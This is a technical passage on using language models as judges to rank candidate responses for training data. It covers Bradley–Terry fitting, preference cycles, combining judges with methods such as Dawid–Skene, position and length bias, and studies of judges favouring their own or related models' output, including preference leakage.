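Software finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. At the best fit, each candidate's expected number of wins equals its actual number. In the winter panel, C beat both B and A, and B beat A, each by two judges to one. Leaving D aside, C won four of its six comparisons, B three and A two. Only differences between strengths matter, so B's can be set to 0. The fit then gives C a strength of 0.47 and A −0.47.

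| Comparison | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| C beats B | 67% | 61% |
| B beats A | 67% | 61% |
| C beats A | 67% | 72% |

The fit differs from the data because each candidate has only one strength, so the gap between C and A has to be the sum of the two smaller gaps. D lost all nine of its comparisons, so lowering its strength always improves the fit, and no finite value is best. A developer can solve this by penalising extreme strengths or by adding a few imaginary ties.

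Bradley–Terry can rate candidates without comparing every pair, as long as the comparisons link all the candidates, and it can handle ties. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) fitted it to a language model's verdicts and counted each tie as half a win for each side. This consistently gave better ratings than asking the language model to score each option directly.

### When the verdicts form a cycle

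Three judges can each be perfectly consistent and still produce a panel that isn't:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | A | B | C |
| Judge 2 | B | C | A |
| Judge 3 | C | A | B |

Majority votes among three judges can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Borda gives every candidate 3 points and Bradley–Terry gives them equal strengths, so both methods produce a three-way tie. A single judge can also produce a cycle, for example by judging one pair on accuracy and another on style.

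If all three verdicts (A over B, B over C and C over A) become DPO pairs, the student can't satisfy them all. The loss depends on the differences Δ_A − Δ_B, Δ_B − Δ_C and Δ_C − Δ_A, which always sum to zero, so they can't all be positive. The average loss over the three pairs never falls below 0.69, its value before training. At best, the pairs cancel out and waste computation. If they come up at different times in training, they push the student one way and then back.

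When a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a knockout tournament hides the inconsistency because it still produces a winner. The order of the matches determines which response wins, and therefore which one the student learns to imitate. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C, but if B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, found that preference cycles were frequent when Qwen3-14B compared enough responses to the same prompt. Cycles were less frequent, but still occurred, when the judge assessed each checklist item separately instead of giving one overall verdict. Because cycles can leave no single best response, they trained a student model to do well against strong competing responses on its weakest criterion. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's Arena-Hard score from 42.4 to 49.2, compared with 44.2 for a version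 that used one overall verdict. The two versions scored almost the same on AlpacaEval, 55.4 and 55.3, so the benefit of separate criteria is uncertain.

Cycles were much rarer in *LLM-RankFusion* (Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues, 2026), where seven models compared search results for relevance. A hundred passages make 161,700 groups of three, and on average no more than 105 formed a cycle for any model. However, the researchers first recorded a tie wherever swapping the order of two passages changed the verdict, which removes many potential cycles. They counted several thousand more groups as inconsistent because of ties. In most of these, the first passage tied with the second and the second with the third, but the third beat the first. This is not necessarily a mistake, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

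Inconsistent verdicts matter more when a developer uses a sorting algorithm to reduce the number of model calls. Merge sort needs at most 49 comparisons for 16 candidates, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair, but it infers the rest by assuming that verdicts are transitive. Some sorting methods are also very sensitive to the starting order. When Zeng and colleagues reversed the initial list, Llama-3-8B's ranking quality fell from 65 to 42 out of 100 with bubble sort, but only from 68 to 66 with heapsort.

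### Combining several judges

Majority vote is the simplest way to combine a panel. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time:

$$
0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784
$$

Independence here means that one judge's mistake on a pair doesn't make the others more likely to be wrong on it. If all three always made the same mistakes, the majority would be right only 70% of the time.

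Averaging the judges' scores keeps information about how much better one response is than another. If the judges' errors are independent and average zero, using three judges instead of one cuts the variance of the error to a third. Averaging also assumes that the judges use the scale in the same way. If one judge gives B an 8 and C a 7, while another gives B a 3 and C a 9, C wins by 8 to 5.5, mainly because the second judge spreads its scores more widely. Subtracting each judge's average from its scores and dividing by their standard deviation reduces this problem.

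A developer who knows how accurate the judges are can weight their votes. The best weight for a judge that is right with probability p is log(p/(1−p)), if the judges' errors are independent given the correct verdict and each judge is equally accurate on every kind of comparison. Judges with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% get weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the first always outvotes the other two. An equal vote among the three would be right only 79% of the time, compared with 90% for the first judge alone. Measuring accuracy requires labelled examples, and with 100 of them, a measured accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

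Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates each judge's errors without labels. It treats the true score t of each response as unknown and gives every judge a table of error rates, where π_kl is the probability that the judge gives score l to a response whose true score is k. If α_k is the overall share of responses with true score k, and judge j gave the response score y_j, then

$$
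P(t = k \mid y_1, \dots, y_m) \;\propto\; \alpha_k \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi^{(j)}_{k,\,y_j} .
$$

Suppose that half of all responses are good. Judges 1 and 2 each accept 90% of good responses and 60% of bad ones. Judge 3 accepts 90% of good responses but only 10% of bad ones. If judges 1 and 2 accept a response and judge 3 rejects it, the products are 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 for good and 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 for bad. The response has only a 20% chance of being good, even though two of the three judges accepted it.

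The software starts by using the average scores as estimates of the true scores. To estimate each judge's error rates, it counts how often the judge gave each score to responses at each estimated true score. It then uses those rates to revise the estimated true scores, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. This requires scores from many instructions, because one instruction provides too little data to estimate a judge's error rates.

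Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the true score. When judges share a misconception, the method counts their agreement as evidence of accuracy and may rate the one judge that was right as less accurate. In the winter example, no judge penalised C's false claim, so the error can't be inferred from the scores. Weights based on labelled examples help here, because the labels can reveal a weakness that the whole panel shares.

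### LLM-PeerReview

Chen and colleagues compare averaging with Dawid–Skene in their system, LLM-PeerReview. Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each answer a question, then all four judge all the answers. The system shuffles the answers and shows each judge overlapping groups of three, first in one order and then reversed. With four answers, this takes eight calls per judge and produces six scores per answer from each judge. The system averages these six into one score, combines the four judges' scores, and selects the highest-scoring answer. The researchers designed it to answer users' questions, but a pipeline could use the selected answer for SFT.

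| Answers from | TriviaQA (facts) | GSM8K | MATH | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best generator overall, Qwen2.5 | 62.5 | 91.5 | 69.3 | 27.6 | 62.7 |
| Selection by the weakest judge, Qwen2 | 74.2 | 88.8 | 61.7 | 23.7 | 62.1 |
| Selection by the best judge, Llama 3.1 | 76.5 | 90.8 | 68.8 | 29.6 | 66.4 |
| Selection by all four, averaged | 76.9 | 92.7 | 69.5 | 30.4 | 67.4 |
| Selection by all four, Dawid–Skene | 77.0 | 93.0 | 71.0 | 30.2 | 67.8 |

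The panel's averaged scores beat Qwen2.5 by 4.7 points, but most of that margin comes from TriviaQA, where Qwen2.5 was the weakest generator and Llama 3.1 alone scored 75.3. Using the best generator for each benchmark would average 65.9, only 1.5 points below the panel. Adding three judges to the best one gained 1 point, and Dawid–Skene gained another 0.4, nearly all of it on MATH. Llama 3.1 was the best judge but not the best generator, as its own answers averaged only 53.5.

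Showing answers in threes was a reasonable compromise between performance and time. On a smaller sample, threes averaged 66.8 and took 49 seconds per question, while pairs averaged 66.0 and took 54 seconds. Showing all four answers in half of their possible orders averaged 67.2 but took 91 seconds.

### The Fellowship of the LLMs

Arif and colleagues designed their system to make preference data and first tested who should judge. They compared six single judges, every jury of two to six of those models, and debates in which a model argued with itself in the roles of a critic, a psychologist and a member of the public. The figures are kappas with human labels on three datasets:

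| Method | FairEval | PandaLM | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.327 | 0.688 | 0.410 |
| GPT-4o in debate | 0.404 | 0.654 | 0.402 |
| Best jury for each dataset | 0.428 | 0.673 | 0.429 |

The juries' results look better than they are. Of the 57 possible juries, a different one came first on each dataset. The winner on FairEval, which has only 80 examples, scored just 0.604 on PandaLM and 0.395 on MT-Bench. GPT-4o alone had a higher average score on PandaLM and MT-Bench than any of the nine juries whose results the researchers list.

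In one pipeline, Llama 3.1 8B answers an instruction, Gemma 2 9B suggests improvements, and Llama revises. After three rounds, GPT-4o labels the best of the three responses as accepted and the other two as rejected. GPT-4o is the only judge, chosen partly for its steady results and lower cost, and partly because it would not be judging its own responses.

Responses from this feedback loop beat Llama's unaided responses 71.8% of the time and Gemma's 73.8%. GPT-4o made those comparisons and also labels the data, so the results show that the loop produces responses its own judge prefers. Arif and colleagues left training a student model on the data to future work, so the data's value for training is unknown.

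### How often judges agree with people

Strong model judges agree with one another more than with people. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026), GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash chose between the responses in 27,734 pairs. They agreed with one another about 82% of the time and with human annotators 68% to 70.5% of the time, which limits how much a panel of them can improve on a single judge. The study excluded questions with objectively correct answers, so these figures mostly measure agreement on matters of taste. On academic and legal advice from Reddit, GPT-5.1 matched users' preferences only about 30% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

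Agreement is higher where one answer is correct. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*. On JudgeBench, a set of pairs labelled for correctness, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the labels on 96% of comparisons and GPT-4o on 67%. A judge that reflects people's taste may still be poor at spotting errors. For example, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, which has human preference labels, but 20th on JudgeBench.

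Raw agreement can also mislead. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 85% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute such gaps to chance agreement. That explains only part of this gap, because 85% agreement with a chance rate of one in three would still give a kappa of about 0.77. The 85% leaves out comparisons that people called ties, so the model's failure to recognise ties probably explains much of the remaining gap.

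### Preference for a position

Many judges favour a response because of its place in the prompt. In Norman and colleagues' tests on MT-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose each position almost equally often, within 0.2 percentage points of the ideal 50%, while Qwen3 8B was off by 19 points. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points, so newer models aren't always less biased. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, which may have affected the results.

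The direction of position preference varies too. Wedgwood and colleagues found that all three of their judges favoured the second response, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 choosing it 61% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini's verdict depended on the order in a *BayesJudge* (2026) test on summaries, it mostly favoured the second text. In a small study, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same model favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. A developer therefore has to measure position preference with the prompt and type of task that the pipeline will use.

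The flip rate, which is the share of verdicts that change when two responses swap places, detects position bias that a judge's overall preference for one position can miss. A judge that wrongly favours the first response in some pairs and the second in others may choose each position half the time. The median flip rate among 16 of Norman and colleagues' judges was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. *Who Judges Matters* reports a reversal rate of 55.4% for its four-family panel. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position matters most when two responses are close in quality, as the top candidates from strong generators often are.

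Repeating a comparison doesn't reveal whether the verdict depends on the order of the responses. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four small judges with greedy decoding. Repeating 100 comparisons in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the responses changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge. On JudgeBench, the judges were right on 60% to 69% of the pairs whose verdicts stayed the same after a swap, and on 47% to 51% of the rest.

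Randomising the order of the two responses takes no extra computation, but it only turns a systematic error into a random one. Swapping the order flipped Qwen3-8B's verdict on 37% of the JudgeBench pairs. For each of these pairs, one of the two orders must give the wrong answer, so a random order would mislabel about half of them, or about 19% of the dataset.

Judging both orders and keeping only stable verdicts removes those errors, but it doubles the number of calls and discards the flipped pairs, which would be half the data for the smallest judge. The stable verdicts can still be wrong. Shaik and colleagues had some success predicting flips from a judge's internal activations during the first call. This might avoid many second calls, but they did not test whether it does, and the method requires access to the model's internals.

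When a judge's verdict changes with the order of the responses, a developer who can read the judge's token probabilities can often still recover its preference. Suppose judge E prefers C to B by 0.4 on the log-odds scale but adds 1.0 to whichever response comes first. With C first, the log-odds for C are 1.4, and C wins. With B first, they are 0.4 − 1.0, or −0.6, and B wins. The average is 0.4, the original preference, which corresponds to a 60% chance for C. Zeng and colleagues use this averaging, which is exact only if position adds the same amount in both orders.

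The equivalent remedy for ranked lists is to shuffle the candidates, rank them again and combine the results. In *Found in the Middle*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) chose the order with the fewest total pairwise disagreements with the sampled rankings, known as the Kemeny ranking. With four candidates, software can find it by checking all 24 possible orders. When GPT-4 sorted arithmetic expressions by value, combining 20 shuffles raised the correlation with the correct order from 0.84 to 0.90. Weaker models generally gained more. On average, five shuffles gave about two thirds of the benefit of 20.

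A judge that ranks 16 candidates in five shuffled orders reads 80 responses, compared with 480 if it judges every pair in both orders. Shuffling may help less with newer judges. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), where models ranked five responses at a time, a response's chance of being ranked first ranged only from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position in the list, compared with 20% if position had no effect.

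### Preference for length

Judges now seem to favour long responses only slightly in ordinary comparisons, despite their reputation for doing so. The longer response won 53.7% of the pairs implied by the rankings in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. For all 21 of Norman and colleagues' judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. These measures don't separate bias from merit. If the longer responses were worse on average, a judge that showed no overall preference for length would still be overrating them. Judges may also value length more than a particular audience does. On questions about academic life, GPT-5.1 favoured longer and more formal answers than Reddit users did.

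One remedy is to estimate the effect of length and remove it. A developer can add a length term to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$
\log\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = s_i - s_j + \gamma(\ell_i - \ell_j)
$$

Here ℓ is the length of a response and γ is the estimated effect of each extra word. If γ is 0.005, a response that is 60 words longer gains 0.3 and wins 57% of the time against an equally good one. Ranking by s alone removes this advantage. But if longer responses tend to be more complete, the adjustment also removes credit they deserve, because γ measures the association between length and winning, whatever its cause. A cruder remedy is to limit the difference in length within training pairs. If the instruction sets a length limit, as the winter instruction does, a program can count the words and the judge can assess the rest.

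### Coarse scores and ties

A judge that scores from 1 to 5 gives many competent responses the same score. If such responses get a 3 with probability 0.1, a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.3, two of them tie 46% of the time. A wider scale doesn't reliably help. In Arif and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.39 with a 5-point scale, 0.38 with 10 points and 0.40 with 100. Chen and colleagues found no consistent trend as the scale went from 3 to 10 levels.

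Averaging the scores of three independent judges would reduce the ties in this example from 46% to 27%. But the two responses have the same chance of each score, so whichever one ranks higher when a tie is broken does so by chance. Weighting each possible score by the probability the judge assigns to it gives finer values, but this too can turn a negligible difference into a ranking.

Comparing tied responses side by side is more useful, because the judge may notice a difference that it missed when scoring them separately. Covering both orders takes two more calls per pair. If the verdict changes with the order, the developer can drop the pair. But dropping every tie removes instructions that all the generators handled equally well or equally badly, so the training data no longer matches the mix of requests that the developer started with.

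## Whether judges favour their own or related output

In the winter example, judges A and B each ranked their own candidate first. If judges do this regardless of the answers' quality, the student learns to write like its judges rather than to write well.

Self-preference occurs when a judge favours its own output more than the quality warrants. Family preference is the same bias towards output from other models in the same developer's line. Preference leakage occurs later, when a judge evaluates the trained student model and overrates it because the judge or a related model wrote the student's training data.

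### The early finding

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model summarise 2,000 news articles that already had human-written summaries. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote which. If two models agreed in their judgements, the support each gave its own summaries against the other's would always add up to 100%. For every pair of models, the total was higher. For example, if GPT-4 gave its own summaries 65% support against GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gave its own 50%, the total would be 115%.

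The models could also sometimes recognise their own summaries. GPT-4 was right in 73.5% of cases. Training on 500 articles made GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 more than 90% accurate, and the versions that recognised their own summaries better also favoured them more. Panickssery and colleagues suspected that recognition causes the preference. When they labelled each summary with its source and swapped the labels, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to the summary that carried their own name, but only for one of the two collections of articles. Llama 2 showed no clear change for either.

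A strong model may be right to prefer its own answer, so that preference alone doesn't prove bias. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that they had not controlled for answer quality. If the rates at which two judges prefer their own answers add up to more than 100%, the judges disagree, each in its own favour, but the total doesn't show which of them is wrong.

### Deserved and undeserved support

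*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) allows for answer quality by comparing a judge's verdicts with those of a panel of three unrelated models. It subtracts the win rate the panel gave the judge's answers from the win rate the judge gave them itself. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a 52.3% win rate against Llama-3.1-70B, but the panel gave them 54.5%, so this measure shows no favouritism in that case. The panel is a rough standard, since it agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 test pairs.

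An overall difference of this kind mixes two errors. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate them. Let Acc be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better. Let L be the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer in those cases, which is deserved self-preference, and U the same probability when its own answer is worse, which is undeserved. Then

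$$
\text{Bias} = \underbrace{(1-\text{Acc})\,U}_{\text{unearned credit}} \;-\; \underbrace{\text{Acc}\,(1-L)}_{\text{unrecognised merit}} .
$$

Suppose a judge's answer is better in 60% of comparisons, and the judge votes for it with probability 0.9 when it is better and 0.4 when it is worse. Unearned credit is 0.16, unrecognised merit is 0.06, and the bias is the difference, 0.10. If the two probabilities were 0.8 and 0.3, both terms would be 0.12 and the bias would be zero, even though the judge would still wrongly vote for its own answer in 12% of comparisons. Qwen2.5-72B's modest result could also reflect errors that offset each other.

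Under this formula, a judge with no preference can also look badly biased. If a weak model's answers are better only 10% of the time and it picks each winner at random, with even odds, it awards itself half the wins and its bias is 40 points. Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models are less biased, but the 41.7 points they measured for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model they tested, is about what random verdicts would have produced.

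### Replacing the judge's own wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues designed a control that distinguishes a confused judge from a self-preferring one:

1. Keep only the questions on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer from another model. Answer keys and program tests settle this for mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, and unrelated models settle it for open-ended tasks.
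2. Record the probability that the judge votes for its own worse answer over the reference, averaged over both orders.
3. Replace the judge's answer with a third model's answer that is also worse than the reference, and record the probability again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first and average the result over the questions.

A judge that can't tell which answer is better should choose a worse answer equally often whether it or another model wrote it. Suppose C joined the winter panel and preferred its own mistaken explanation to B's correct one with probability 0.70. If C also preferred another model's version of the same mistake to B's answer with probability 0.65, only the 0.05 difference would be due to C having written the text.

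The team applied the control to four earlier sets of experiments, covering 16 judges and 37,448 comparisons. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general requests | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, general requests | 22.3 | 10.4 | 11.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, translation | 42.4 | 39.3 | 3.1 |
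| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 18.7 | 31.3 | −12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0 | 42.7 | 19.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2 | 70.0 | −22.8 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B was indeed flipping coins. Its enormous bias in Chen and colleagues' data disappears completely.

The paper describes its headline figure, 89.6%, in two ways. The abstract reads as if the findings that remain statistically significant covered 89.6% of the effect. The introduction attributes 89.6% of the effect to the judges' uncertainty, which would leave about a tenth for self-preference. The results for individual judges support the introduction. Across the 50 combinations of judge and dataset outside the news summaries, 89.6% is the average relative fall from the first column of the table to the last. Most of the time when judges vote for their own worse answer, they would also have voted for a worse answer from another source.

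That average understates how common self-preference is, because a negative difference counts as a fall of more than 100%. With the news summaries included, the preference stays statistically significant in 28 of 54 combinations. In those 28, the average fall is 75%, leaving a preference of about 10 percentage points. A judge that favours its own wrong answers by 10 points is a real problem for a ranking stage.

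The remaining bias is concentrated in the larger judges. On MMLU, the difference was 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B, 19.3 for Qwen2.5-72B and 23.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. This reverses the ordering that Chen and colleagues found. Large judges produce fewer wrong answers, so their total bias is small, but they favour the wrong answers they do produce. Some of these figures rest on very few questions, with only 50 for Qwen2.5-72B. Restricting the comparison to models that gave the same wrong answer led to similar results, so the pattern isn't only due to the judge treating its own wrong answer as correct.

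The news summaries, where the discussion began, show no self-preference under the control. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both supported other models' worse summaries much more than their own. However, the replacement summaries came from newer models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 in GPT-4's case. These may have been better than the judges' own summaries, even when they lost to the reference, so the large negative values probably overstate any bias against the judges' own output.

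### Current models ranking one another

The judges in those experiments are mostly from 2024 or earlier. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight recent models on 620 questions that doctors had asked while treating patients. Every model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers with the authorship hidden. The study measures self-preference by taking the average rank that the seven other models gave an answer and subtracting the rank that the model that wrote it gave the same answer.

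| Model | Average rank from the other models | Average rank from itself | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

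All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Roytburg and colleagues' objection also applies here, but only to some of them. A judge that ranked at random would place every answer at 4.5 on average, so a noisy judge moves its own answers towards the middle of the list. This could explain the gains of the two Qwen models, whose answers the others placed near the bottom, but not those of Claude Opus 5, whose answers were already near the top, or GPT-5.6 Sol, which moved its own from the middle to the top.

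Consistent preferences could still explain much of the effect. If GPT-5.6 Sol favours certain features in a medical answer, it will include them in its own answers and reward them in any model's. The doctors' review that could show whether those preferences are good was unfinished. The cause matters less for a training pipeline, because either way the judge steers the student towards answers like the judge's own.

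A judge's raw scores can hide a self-preference that its rankings reveal. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, on a five-point scale, than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of the competition. Terra is probably a strict marker in general. Comparing raw scores between judges would therefore have missed self-preference in Terra, one of the two worst cases.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour their own selections when those selections contain none of their own writing. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, 30 times over, and all ten then scored the 300 selections on a seven-point scale. The selections were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the right model half the time, against 10% by chance. Seven of the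 judges gave their own selections higher average scores. But after the team adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, judges favoured their own selections by only 0.003 points.

The contrast between the two studies has several possible explanations, since medicine and storytelling differ in many ways. The simplest is that self-preference depends on how a text is written, and judges that saw only a choice of ready-made sentences had no familiar prose to favour.

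### The same effect within a family

If models favour text written by other models in their family, barring them from judging their own answers would not be enough to prevent bias. *Who Judges Matters*, published in September 2026, tested for this preference with its 9,312 verdicts from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. No model judged its own text.

The gap between a judge's support for its own family's answers and its support for other families' answers mostly reflected answer quality, not family preference. The gap had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of each family's answers. It made Qwen, whose answers were the best in the pool, look strongly biased at 16.0 percentage points, and Yi, whose answers were the worst, look neutral at −0.4.

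The reason becomes clear when the support that judge family j gives candidate family c is written as a sum:

$$
P(j,c) = \tfrac{1}{2} + b_c + \gamma_{jc}
$$

Here b_c is the general strength of the candidate family, and γ_jc is the extra support from this particular judge. Comparing different candidates under the same judge leaves b in the result. Comparing different judges on the same candidate cancels it. The corrected question is therefore whether Qwen's answers get more support from the Qwen judge than from the other three:

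| Candidate family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three | Lift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

All four lifts are positive and statistically significant, and they average 6.7 points. (Llama's figures don't subtract exactly because of rounding.) Random verdicts would pull support towards 50%, which might explain Yi's lift but not the others, because the other three judges moved support for their relatives across 50% or further above it. Controlling for quality with human verdicts didn't change the effect. However, the two annotators agreed on only about two thirds of the pairs, so they could have missed smaller differences in quality.

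Familiar wording may partly explain this preference. In the study, judges assigned tokens from a relative about twice the probability, on average, of tokens from another family. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116 on the log-odds scale, but the effect remained statistically significant. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, because similar training could make a judge both better at predicting a relative's text and more likely to favour the kind of answer the relative gives. An experiment that made text more predictable without changing its quality would provide stronger evidence.

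Changing the judges often changed the winner. A panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates gave a different outcome from a balanced panel, with one judge from each family, in 18.5% of comparisons. Some of that difference is ordinary disagreement between judges, and some is a preference for responses in a certain position. An all-Gemma panel disagreed with the balanced panel 58.3% of the time, mainly because Gemma tended to pick whichever response came first.

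Position preference also hides family preference. The study counted a pair as a tie if the verdict changed with the order, which happened more than half the time. Among the pairs with stable verdicts, the lift was 21.1 points, so the 6.7 points may well be too low for judges less sensitive to order. The higher figure isn't a better estimate, because it comes from a selected set of pairs in which some judges appear more than others.

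### Preference leakage

Developers usually test a student model with another model as judge, often one from the company whose model wrote the training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, investigated whether this inflates the student's results. They distinguish three relationships between the judge and the model that generated the data: the two are the same model, one learned from the other, or both belong to the same family.

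Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers, then had the original three models compare the resulting students in pairs. They used base models as students because chat models might already have been trained on output from one of the judges.

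For each student, the leakage score compares the win rate from the related judge with the average of that win rate and the one from the other judge:

$$
\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right), \qquad \bar W_i = \frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}
$$

W_ij is the win rate that judge j gives the student trained on model i's answers. Suppose that GPT-4o and Gemini each compare the two students and give their own student 60% of the wins. Each student's average across the two judges is then 50%, and the score is 20%.

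| Student | The two models that wrote data and judged | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Llama and Gemini | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Llama | 1.0% | 2.3% |

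If two students were evenly matched on average, a score of 37.1% would mean that each won about 69% of comparisons under its related judge and 31% under the other, so the choice of judge would determine which student looked better.

The pair of GPT-4o and Llama shows almost no leakage, most likely because the score measures disagreement between two judges. If GPT-4o and Llama favour the same features, they return similar win rates and the score is close to zero, even if both overrate both students. Their high scores when either is paired with Gemini fit this explanation, but they would also fit if Gemini strongly favours its own student and the other two judges are fairly neutral. A near-zero score therefore doesn't show that a judge from this pair is safe to use on the other's student.

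Leakage weakens as the relationship becomes more distant. Li and colleagues varied it for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relationship between the data's author and the judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The author learned from the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| The author learned from the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, closely related versions | 8.9% |
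| Same family, older versions as judges | 2.8% |

The second and third rows are the most worrying for developers. In both, a Mistral model that had learned from GPT-4o or Gemini wrote the answers used to train a fresh Mistral student, and the preference weakened very little over the two steps. A developer who uses only open-weight generators can therefore still have a student related to a commercial judge, if one of those generators learned from the judge's output.

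The average score also depends on the training method. It was 23.6% when the student was trained with SFT on the related model's answers, and 5.2% when the related model only chose between two of the student's own responses and the student learned from those choices with DPO. This favours pipelines that train a student on its own responses. The comparison doesn't cover the common case where other models write both responses in a DPO pair. The chosen responses could then carry a generator's style into the student, much as SFT does.

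The judges were poor at recognising their students' writing, with accuracy between 30% and 53%. A small classifier trained for the task identified which of the three students had written a response 82.4% of the time. The students' writing had evidently picked up recognisable patterns, which the judges favoured without being able to tell which student had written the response. This result doesn't fit well with Panickssery and colleagues' idea that preference depends on recognition.

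AlpacaEval 2 uses a GPT-4 model as its judge, so it may overrate students that learned from answers by GPT models. A developer can guard against this by testing the student with judges unrelated to any model in the pipeline and on tasks with known answers. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on mathematics.

### Barring judges from ranking their own answers

In the winter panel, the comparison with a fixed answer gives A's answer a gain of 2 places, because A ranked it first and the other two judges ranked it third. B's answer gained 1.5 places. One instruction isn't enough to tell how A and B usually behave, but repeating the calculation over a few thousand would be.

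The usual remedy is to ignore a judge's verdicts on its own answer. Judge A then ranks only B, C and D, judge B ranks only A, C and D, and both put C first, as E already did. C, the mistaken answer, had won by a narrow margin. It now wins every comparison unanimously, because the only verdicts against it were those in which A and B preferred their own correct answers.

The rule is still a good one. Over many instructions, a model that both generates and judges will sometimes be wrong, and Roytburg and colleagues' results suggest that a large model's preference for its own output does the most harm in those cases. But the example shows that removing a bias can make an individual result worse if the biased verdicts happened to be right.

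Barring models from judging their own output doesn't stop them from favouring related models. If C is a smaller model from A's developer, A's second-place ranking of C is also suspect. Excluding related judges too would leave only E to compare C with B, since A is related to C and B wrote one of the answers. With generators from several families, a pipeline quickly runs out of judges that are unrelated to all of them.

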